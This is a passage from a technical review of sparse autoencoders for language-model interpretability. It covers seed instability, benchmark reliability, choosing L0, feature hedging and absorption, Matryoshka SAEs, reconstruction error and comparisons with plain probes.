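Heap and colleagues ran the reverse control by fitting ordinary SAEs to language models with random weights, and they still obtained good descriptions. A description therefore counts as evidence about what a model learned in training only after comparison with both a random dictionary and a random network.

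### Different dictionaries from the same model

Retraining an SAE with a new random seed changes many of its latents. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of latents were shared between such runs. The latents also depend on the SAE's size. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that larger SAEs contained some information that smaller ones had missed and also divided the smaller ones' latents differently.

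The other 70% may still be genuine. If each run found a random 30% of a layer's features, two runs would share 30% of their latents even if every latent were genuine. But the runs could be dividing the same activations in different ways that are equally good and equally arbitrary. Latents that recur across seeds are safer to interpret, and a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

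Better SAEs might solve some of these problems, but researchers need reliable tests to tell which SAEs are better. Chanin checked six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial data so that he could compare their scores with a known answer, and added a perfect SAE with the true directions and activations built in.

A test can intervene on latents and still be a bad measure of whether those latents are right. One such test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), automates the experiment with professors and nurses. It removes the latents most associated with an unwanted concept and measures how much a classifier's bias shrinks. At the standard setting of ten latents, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it removed 500, better SAEs tended to score lower. On another ablation test, targeted probe perturbation, SAEs of Gemma 2 2B scored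 lower the longer they had trained.

Probing did better. On the artificial data, its scores generally rose with SAE quality, but they reached 0.99 even for SAEs whose directions matched the true ones only moderately well. The most reliable version used 113 datasets instead of five, but it still struggled to distinguish between SAEs of the same kind with slightly different settings.

Chanin also measured how much a score changes when repeating the same test on the same SAE. For the five-dataset probing test with one latent, two single scores have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the best random baseline is only 0.03, so a finding of "no clear difference" on such a test partly reflects noise in the test.

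### Judging latents by what they do

Most descriptions of latents are based on the text that activates them. Liu and Deng infer each latent's role from the weights, without running any text through the model. They use a latent's encoder row to find which input tokens activate it, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for transcoders. To find which tokens it promotes, they take the dot products of its decoder column with the vectors for possible next tokens.

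About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 SAEs promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of "freezer" and "cold", though the share depends on where Liu and Deng drew the line between coherent and incoherent groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, early-layer latents mostly detected input tokens, while late-layer latents mostly promoted output tokens.

They then removed 100 such latents per layer, each on the prompts that activated it most strongly. They paired each one with a latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder column of similar length, but did not promote a coherent group. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the coherent latent changed the score of its top token more. This is partly expected, because a direction that matches an output token raises that token's score unless later layers interfere. Still, the result confirms that the weights predict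 an effect in the running model.

Other latents affect which tokens the next attention layer attends to. Some make a token attend to tokens that carry particular information, and others make a token receive more attention from later ones. Removing a latent of the first kind typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing its partner. A description based on topics or words would miss this role, and a test that measured only changes in a related output word could wrongly suggest that the latent did nothing.

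Hoang and colleagues tested whether a latent has the same effect in different contexts. They removed the same latent in many contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few latents had one consistent effect. Latents involved in recalling a city's country often had effects that varied along a few directions. Latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt had much more scattered effects.

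We should expect a latent that helps with copying to have scattered effects, because the word to copy differs between prompts. Such a latent can be important for the model's answer even though removing it doesn't make any fixed set of words more or less likely. Steering with its direction would probably be unreliable for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues compared interpretability with steering in 90 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for three language models. They scored interpretability by how accurately a language model could predict the activity of an SAE's latents from descriptions of them. To score steering, they had another language model judge whether it introduced the intended concept while keeping the response fluent and relevant. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

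The correlation between readability and steering performance was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with an L0 of about 50. It was 0.18 at an L0 of 320 and slightly negative at still higher values, but these figures are uncertain because there were only 15 SAEs at each level. The overall correlation disappeared when Wang and colleagues selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. Those latents steered better than ones chosen by an earlier method. Wang and colleagues compared average scores for whole SAEs, so this does not show that any particular readable latent steers poorly.

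Transcoders are another answer to the same criticism, because they have to predict what a layer computes. The results from the sparse transformer favour them, but do not show that they would pass the other controls. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders with frozen weights.

### Finding concepts nobody had listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the disappointing results come from using SAEs for the wrong task. A researcher who wants to detect basketball players or make a chatbot talk about the Golden Gate Bridge already knows the concept. They can train a classifier on examples to detect it, or prompt the model to mention it. In the studies the paper reviews, these simple methods usually beat SAEs.

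A researcher who does not know which concept to look for has no examples to train a classifier on, but an SAE provides a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues point to a study that searched such a list for concepts that predict which news headlines people click on. The attribution graphs can also reveal concepts the researcher did not specify, such as the model's representation of Texas as an intermediate step to answering "Austin". These concepts may be familiar ones, such as surprise, and are unknown only in the sense that the researcher could not have named them beforehand as the answer to the question.

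This defence works best when the aim is to learn about text. If a latent for surprise correlates with clicks, a new experiment with headlines can test whether surprise makes people click, even if the language model doesn't use the latent. Showing that the model itself relies on surprise would still require changing its activations. In both cases, the finding needs a test on fresh data, because when so many latents are tested, some will correlate with clicks by chance. If none of 73,728 latents were related to clicks, about 740 would still pass a statistical test at the 1% level.

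Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they mention some newer positive results. The person who switched off the gender latents in the classifier used them both to discover which unwanted concept the classifier was using and then to remove it.

### When a latent is silent

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line. After a line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and changing them there altered the word at the end of the next line. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that the transcoder may lack latents for some planned words.

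A latent can also be inactive for other reasons. It may have fallen just below the threshold or lost its place to stronger latents, as the plural did in the example. The model may represent the concept at another token or in another layer. Changing the rabbit latents affected the rhyme only at the line break, so a search at the wrong word would have found nothing. A more specific latent may also have activated instead, a problem known as absorption.

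An inactive latent is stronger evidence that the model isn't using a concept if the latent is usually active when the model does use it. Suppose the latent is active in 80% of cases where the model uses the concept and 1% of cases where it doesn't, and that use and non-use are equally likely beforehand. Finding the latent inactive then lowers the probability of use from 50% to 17%. If the latent is active in only 30% of cases of use, the probability falls only to 41%. To estimate how often the latent is active during use, a researcher has to identify cases of use without relying on the latent, for example by changing a direction found with a probe and checking whether the output changes.

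Another check is to remove the reconstruction error from *x*. In the example with the parents in Paris, the error is the missing 1*n*, and removing it lowers the score from 1 to −1. The verb therefore depends on something outside the active latents, but it would take further tests to show that this is the plural.

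## What goes wrong when too few features may be active?

Papers on SAEs usually treat L0, the average number of active latents per token, as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value. If L0 is lower than the number of features present in a typical activation vector, the SAE can get a lower error with latents that don't match the features than with latents that do.

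### Models with a known L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first used artificial activations made from features they had chosen. Their smaller model had five features at right angles to one another. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, *f*₀, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five feature directions. The researchers then started an SAE from the correct dictionary, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away from that dictionary. BatchTopK allows a fractional L0 because it fixes only the average number of active latents. The latents for the four features other than *f*₀ each gained a positive component of *f*₀, but no component of one another. The *f*₀ component was negative when the correlation was −0.4, and there was no mixing when the correlation was zero.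 Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features at all.

The larger model had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11.

| L0 of the SAE | What the latents represent |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes features, especially the latents for frequent features |
| 11 | each latent matches one feature |
| 18 | many latents are correct, but others mix features |

When both were limited to five active latents (an L0 of 5), the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. More training would not have helped, because training minimises this error and the wrong dictionary, which the SAE had learned, scored lower.

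The damage can also be hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong.

### Why a mixed latent has a lower error

The effect already appears with two features and one latent. Suppose that *f*₁ appears alone with probability 1 − *q* and together with *f*₀ with probability *q*. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The latent's direction is *f*₁ tilted by an angle *θ* towards *f*₀:

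*l* = cos *θ* · *f*₁ + sin *θ* · *f*₀

The SAE rebuilds an input *x* as (*l* · *x*)*l*, which leaves a squared error of ‖*x*‖² − (*l* · *x*)². For *f*₁ alone, this is 1 − cos²*θ*, or sin²*θ*. For both features together, it is 2 − (cos *θ* + sin *θ*)², or 1 − sin 2*θ*. The expected error is therefore

*E* = (1 − *q*) sin²*θ* + *q*(1 − sin 2*θ*)

At *θ* = 0, the latent is *f*₁, and the error is *q* with slope −2*q*. A small tilt lowers the error for any *q* above zero, because the error on inputs with *f*₁ alone rises with the square of the angle, while the error on the other inputs falls in proportion to the angle. The angle that minimizes the error satisfies tan 2*θ* = 2*q*/(1 − *q*).

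| *q* | Best angle | Error with *f*₁ alone as the latent | Error at the best angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 13° | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 32° | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two more general results. The first concerns an SAE that has a latent for each of two features but may use only one latent at a time. If the features sometimes occur together, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes them. The second applies to TopK SAEs and any number of features at right angles to each other. If some inputs contain more than *K* active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, because tilting a latent slightly towards a feature that the SAE leaves out lowers the error.

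The proofs do not explain why the direction of mixing depended on the correlation. They predict a positive tilt even for unrelated features, but the trained SAEs showed none. A likely reason is the decoder bias, the constant vector that an SAE adds to every reconstruction, which the proofs omit. The bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latent only has to supply the difference from that average. If a latent is active exactly when *f*₁ is present, the best amount of *f*₀ to add to its output is

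*P*(*f*₀ when *f*₁ is present) − *P*(*f*₀ when *f*₁ is absent)

This is zero for independent features and negative for features that tend to exclude each other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports experiments that fit this pattern, using SAEs with a single latent trained on two features. When the features were independent, the latent represented only the first, and the bias contained the second with a coefficient of 0.2, equal to its frequency. When the second feature appeared on 10% of inputs with the first and 20% of inputs without it, the latent gained a negative component of the second. When the second feature appeared only with the first, on 20% of those inputs, the latent's component of the second was about a quarter as large as its component of the first. The tilt of 13° in the table implies almost the same ratio, 0.24.

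They call this mixing "hedging". In their experiments it came from having too few latents, whereas in *Sparse but Wrong* there are enough latents but too few may be active. To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2b, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old latents lost components that the new ones now represented. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the largest component responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

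A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a small dictionary did. This smaller effect is consistent with *Sparse but Wrong*, because the test only detects components of features that get one of the 64 new latents. It could miss two old latents that mix each other's features.

### What the usual plots miss

In the toy model, the correct dictionary has higher error than a wrong one when L0 is below its true value, but not when L0 is at or above it. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so when one method has lower error than another at the same L0, researchers cannot tell whether it found better features or mixed them more effectively.

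Reconstruction can be a misleading measure in other ways too. *SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 artificial features, some of them arranged in hierarchies, with a true L0 of 34. SAEs that choose their latents by matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more variance and recovered the features less well. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best latents.

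Setting L0 to the correct value does not guarantee that an SAE will learn the right features. Korznikov and colleagues used the true L0 in the artificial test, and most types of SAE still failed it.

### Absorption

In the example with *f*₀ and *f*₁, giving the SAE a second latent removes the reconstruction error without producing the correct dictionary. One latent can represent *f*₁, and the other can represent the sum *f*₁ + *f*₀. A single active latent is then enough for either input. For *q* = 0.5, the errors are:

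| Latents | Active at once | Error of the correct dictionary | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the latent for *f*₁ does not activate whenever *f*₀ is present, even though *f*₁ is present too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It arises when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". The latent for "short" takes on the direction of "starts with S", and the latent for "starts with S" no longer activates on that word.

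A sparsity penalty favours absorption even if there are enough latents and no fixed limit on how many may be active. Suppose that "starts with S" appears without "short" with probability *p*₁ and with it with probability *p*₂. Let the latent for "short" carry a share *δ* of the "starts with S" direction, while the general latent's activation falls by *δ* on that word. The reconstruction is perfect for every *δ* from 0 to 1, but the average sum of the activations is

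*p*₁ + (2 − *δ*)*p*₂

This sum is smallest at *δ* = 1, when the general latent does not activate on "short". An L1 penalty therefore pushes *δ* towards 1, however small its weight.

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to give the first letters of words. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It was a fairly good classifier, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", even though the model could identify that word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to a probe for the letter S as latent 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

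Removing latent 1085, the "short" latent, had a far larger effect on the model's spelling answer than removing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it, removing the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that latent 1085 carried the information about the letter. Someone who inspected only the strongest activations of latent 6510 would have had no reason to expect the gap.

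The same study defines an absorption rate for a letter. The numerator is the number of tokens on which a probe detects the letter, all the letter's main latents are inactive, and another latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the answer. The denominator is the number of tokens the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter. Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, and the rate rose as L0 decreased and as the number of latents increased. The measure probably understates the problem, because it misses cases where the main latent is only weakened or several latents share its role.

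The test of the effect on the answer also fails in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has already copied the letter to another token and changing the original token has little effect. *SAEBench* (2025) therefore compares activations and the probe's direction instead. Absorption rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

More latents reduce hedging but increase absorption, so changing the size of the dictionary exchanges one problem for the other.

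### Splitting and composition

Feature splitting, where several specific latents replace a general one, also becomes more common at a low L0. In another SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter, so a researcher who finds both has lost little. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still works on most words.

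To detect splitting, researchers train a probe on the best latent for a letter, then add others one at a time. If adding one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold and treats a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. Both cut-offs are conventions, and the number of splits counted depends partly on them.

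An SAE can also merge independent features, which is called composition. For example, it can represent a red triangle with one active latent instead of two, one for "red" and one for "triangle". The single latent can easily reconstruct the sum of the two features, but someone studying the dictionary may then conclude that the model has a special concept of red triangles when it has only separate concepts of a colour and a shape.

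### Checking whether L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that does not require knowing the true features. If many latents contain a little of the same frequent feature, their decoder directions become more alike. When two latents have main features at right angles and contain amounts *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ of a shared feature, their cosine similarity is *γ*₁*γ*₂, so 0.3 in each gives 0.09 instead of zero. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents and look for the L0 at which this average is lowest.

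In the model with 50 features, similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b over a wide range of L0 values. In layer 12 of Gemma, similarity was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. In layer 5, similarity was nearly flat over a long range but rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. In both Gemma and Llama, probes that used a few latents performed best near the L0 where this rise began.

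The agreement with probing matters because the two measures have little in common. Probing uses labelled text, while the other measure uses only the decoder's weights. The probing tests are also the version Chanin found most reliable.

From these results, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The two settings of *Qwen-Scope*, 50 and 100, are also well below this range, although it covers different models.

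The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which comes from a few layers of two small models. *A is for Absorption* also suggests lower values. When its researchers used the single best latent for each first letter, the F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50–100 in the second half. They warn against treating this as an optimum because the result varied between letters. The layer 12 probes in *Sparse but Wrong* used 16 latents, so some latents can detect cases that others miss. The best L0 may therefore be higher for a combination of latents than for a latent that has to represent a concept alone.

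Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. It could be most useful for models of biological or chemical data, which may lack labelled concepts for probing.

They also suspect that a low L0 explains some of the disappointing results with steering. If a latent contains parts of many related features, adding its direction activates all of them. A negative component in the latent may not correspond to any concept. For example, moving away from "Harry Potter" is not a meaningful part of "French poetry". They did not test whether SAEs with a higher L0 steer better.

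### When L0 is too high

Raising L0 too far also causes errors. In *SynthSAEBench*, latents at a higher L0 caught more of the cases where their feature was present, but also activated more often where it was absent. The best F1 that SAEs reached at any L0 setting was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on labelled examples.

In Gemma-2-2b, BatchTopK SAEs did worse than JumpReLU SAEs on probing when L0 was very high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. In their toy model, JumpReLU SAEs reached an L0 close to the true one under many different sparsity penalties.

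BatchTopK's single threshold can also be too strict for some latents and too loose for others. To check for this, the researchers measured how strongly ordinary activation vectors point along each latent's direction. Directions that mix many features should give a wide spread of values around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a second group of large values appeared. The researchers suspect that some latents became cleaner while others began to mix features, but they did not identify which latents changed.

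### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

Matryoshka training addresses absorption by making it costly. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divided a dictionary of 65,536 latents into five nested ones, the smallest with 2,048. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

*L* = Σₘ ‖*x* − *x*′ₘ‖²

where *x*′ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is in a larger one, the smallest has to rebuild the S direction without help from the "short" latent. Switching off the general latent on "short" would then increase the loss.

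At an L0 of 40 in Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAEs had an average absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. They needed one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAEs needed three. They had modest drawbacks, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72% and taking about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also report much better scores on SCR and targeted probe perturbation, but these two tests did worst in Chanin's audit, so the first-letter results are better evidence that the method works as designed.

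The smallest dictionary is prone to hedging because it has few latents. Absorption subtracts a specific feature from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two effects cancel by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the smaller dictionary gave almost perfect latents. In Gemma-2-2b, making each dictionary's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved probing and reduced splitting. Chanin and colleagues do not expect one set of weights to suit every feature, because features differ in how often they occur together.

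Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) changed the training text instead. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, they replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." to break up words that usually occur together. The table shows their scores for Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B. A score of 100 means no absorption.

| L0 | Ordinary text | Text with masked tokens |
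|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped at the lowest values of L0, but raising L0 from 20 to 40 helped more. The same was true in Pythia-160M. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the score from 86.1 to 88.5, while increasing L0 to 40 without masking raised it to 91.6.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find the right L0 automatically by adjusting it during training to minimise the similarity between decoder directions. This worked well in toy models, but in language models it needed so much tuning that it was of limited use. Similarity changes little with L0 near the minimum, and an SAE whose L0 briefly drops below the right value may not recover.

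### Is there one true L0?

In the toy models, the best L0 for an SAE depends on how many latents it has as well as on the data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. Even at that L0, the latents mixed in some features that had no latent of their own. An SAE for a language model probably never has a latent for every feature, so a recommended L0 applies only to a particular layer and dictionary size.

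The number of features may also vary widely between tokens, as BatchTopK's counts suggest, and an average can then be too low for some tokens and too high for others. It is also unclear what counts as one feature. The word "short" could count as one or as several, including its meaning, its first letter and its part of speech. If many features are weak, the total also depends on how weak a feature must be to count as absent.

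An L0 of 200 is also hard to reconcile with the simplest picture of superposition. Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 dimensions, so 200 features of equal strength with random directions would produce typical noise of √(200/2304), or about 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, an SAE with 32,768 latents would then produce more than 1,400 false alarms per token. Features that occur together may overlap less than random directions do, or many of the 200 active latents may be weak or represent parts of the same feature. The similarity check cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it tests only whether latents have become less alike, not whether each active latent corresponds to one feature of the model.

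## What information is lost when activations are set to zero?

Suppose an activation vector is the sum of four concepts at right angles to one another, with strengths of 4, 3, 1 and 1. Its squared length is 16 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 27. A TopK code with *K* = 2 keeps the two strongest concepts and loses the other two. It still retains 25 of the 27, or 93%, which would be a good score for an SAE.

Weak signals are at risk of being set to zero because the error from dropping a concept grows with the square of its strength. Dropping a concept of strength 1 adds a sixteenth as much error as dropping one of strength 4, even if the model's next word depends on the weaker one.

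Rare signals can be lost because the number of latents is limited. Training minimises the average squared error over all tokens. A concept of strength 4 that occurs on one token in 100,000 adds 0.00016 to that average if it has no latent of its own. A concept of strength 1 that occurs on one token in 100 adds 0.01, about 60 times as much, so it is more likely to get a latent.

A threshold also removes differences in strength among the concepts below it. With a threshold of 0.8, strengths of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 all become zero. This loses the most information when the evidence is spread across many weak signals. Suppose that 100 concepts, each with a strength of 0.1, are all evidence that a user wants to do harm. A probe that gives each a weight of 0.1 gets a total of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as clear a reading as a single concept of strength 1 would give. In the sparse code, all 100 strengths are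 zero. An SAE could avoid this by learning one latent for the whole combination, but only if the combination is common enough.

### How large the error is

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average ‖*x* − *x*′‖² / average ‖*x* − *m*‖²

where *x*′ is the reconstruction of *x* and *m* is the mean activation vector. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page about an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, lists an explained variance of 0.75, so the FVU is 0.25.

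Allowing more active latents reduces the error, but slowly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives residuals for sparse autoencoders with 8,192 latents on image captions. For Gemma 3 1B, the residual was 0.277 with 32 active latents, 0.234 with 64 and 0.201 with 128. Each doubling reduced the residual by about 15%. At that rate, halving the residual from 0.277 would take more than 600 active latents.

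A low FVU can also hide a large error. In the opening example, adding a fifth concept with a strength of 100 and raising *K* to 3 would increase the share kept from 93% to 99.98%, with the same two concepts missing. Something similar happens in real models, where a few coordinates take on extreme values at a few tokens, often including the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. If *w* is that direction's share, the error splits into

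FVU = *w* × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − *w*) × FVU(everything else)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The total therefore understates the error in everything else by a factor of 1/(1 − *w*). For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs with 64 active latents explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models tested, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was between 12% and 33%. Principal component analysis, which describes every vector using the same 64 directions, did worse than the SAEs.

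Some published SAEs have the same problem. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the error outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the total error, versus about 1.02–1.05 times in the original Gemma Scope. The ratio is about 99 for *Qwen-Scope*, but its developers had excluded vectors of extreme length from the training data. The ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan also excluded such vectors, which made up less than 1% of the total.

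A strong direction can also crowd out weaker ones. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with extreme values pointed partly along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan therefore subtracted that direction from the activations, trained an SAE on the rest, and added the direction back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models.

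### The predictable part of the error

If the error were random noise, there would be little more to learn from it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of it a linear map could predict from the original activation vector. They wrote the error as

*x* − *x*′ = *Bx* + *r*

and fitted the matrix *B* by linear regression on 150,000 activation vectors. They then measured its accuracy on 97,000 others. *Bx* is the linear part of the error, and the remainder *r* is the non-linear part.

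Missing latents produce mostly linear error and thresholds produce mostly non-linear error, although the split is not clean. For example, a concept may have a direction at right angles to all the others. If the dictionary has no latent for that direction, the error along it equals the concept's strength, which a linear map predicts perfectly. If the dictionary has a latent with a threshold of 1, and the strength varies evenly between 0 and 2, the error equals the strength when the strength is below 1 and is zero otherwise. The best straight line explains only 20% of the variance of this error.

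Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. A linear probe explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, so the activations can be used to predict which tokens an SAE will reconstruct badly. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, but this doesn't fully explain the linear error. If it did, the linear error *Bx* would point in the same direction as the activation *x*, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

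In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the non-linear part stayed roughly constant when L0 was also roughly constant. In other layers, the non-linear part fell somewhat. If the pattern in the middle layers continues, adding latents without raising L0 will never remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues had already found that their SAEs' error seemed to level off above zero as they added latents.

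*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that missing latents cause much of the linear error. SAEs trained only on clinical text had a smaller error on such text than Gemma Scope, and a linear map could predict less of that error. A general-purpose dictionary probably lacks latents for many medical concepts because those concepts are rare in ordinary text.

The makeup of the non-linear part is less clear. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the one for the non-linear part did only slightly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were a little harder to describe. Choosing the active latents with a search algorithm instead of the encoder reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the non-linear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of that part. Some of the error may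 come from dense or curved variables, which a short list of directions cannot describe well.

### Loss after substitution

The size of an error does not show how much it matters to the model. To measure that, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions while the model runs and compare its loss on the next token. For the Gemma 2 2B SAE, Neuronpedia gives a loss of 2.94 with the original activations, 3.05 with the reconstructions, and 12.44 with the activations ablated. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

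(12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 0.99

This looks almost perfect because the comparison is lenient. The ablated model is about as good as guessing, since a model that gave all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 12.45. The increase in loss from 2.94 to 3.05 raises perplexity from 18.9 to 21.1, or by about 12%.

Engels and colleagues also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately. Adding either part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both contain information that the model uses.

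Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors do more harm than other errors of the same size. As Engels and colleagues recount, in 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with activation vectors shifted by the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions raised the loss more, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, instead shifted the vectors along the difference between two real activation vectors. The SAE errors did no more harm than these shifts.

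The choice of comparison matters because later layers do not respond equally to all directions. Suppose they respond to only 200 of 2,304 dimensions. A random shift then has on average 9% of its squared length in those 200 dimensions, while the difference between two real activation vectors probably has much more. An SAE's error is the part of a real activation that it fails to reconstruct, so comparing it with differences between real activations seems fairer. That comparison suggests that the errors are about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size.

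Newer methods reduce the harm in different ways. In the models where one direction dominates, removing it before training and adding it back afterwards made the increase in loss up to 44% smaller, according to Delisle and Tan. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues gave a few SAEs a short round of further training with the language model in the loop. The loss was

*L* = (*E* + *αβ* KL) / (1 + *β*), with *α* = *E* / KL

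where *E* is the reconstruction error and KL measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's probabilities for the next token. The training treats *α* as a constant. It puts the two terms on the same scale, so *β* sets how much the predictions count relative to the reconstruction. This should favour signals that are weak but important for the output. Signals that matter only for rare tasks may still disappear, because the loss is an average over ordinary text.

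### Sparse codes against plain probes

Another way to find out what is missing is to test how well a classifier can do a task using only the sparse code. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared it with probes that used the original activations of Gemma 2 9B, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

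The researchers expected the latents to help most when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. A probe that can use only a few meaningful units should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. To make the comparison fair, they tested whether someone who picks the best method on validation data would do better if SAE probes were among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, that person would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall than without them. Adding SAE probes also gave no average improvement under any of the difficult conditions.

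An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. This raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could also use the whole text.

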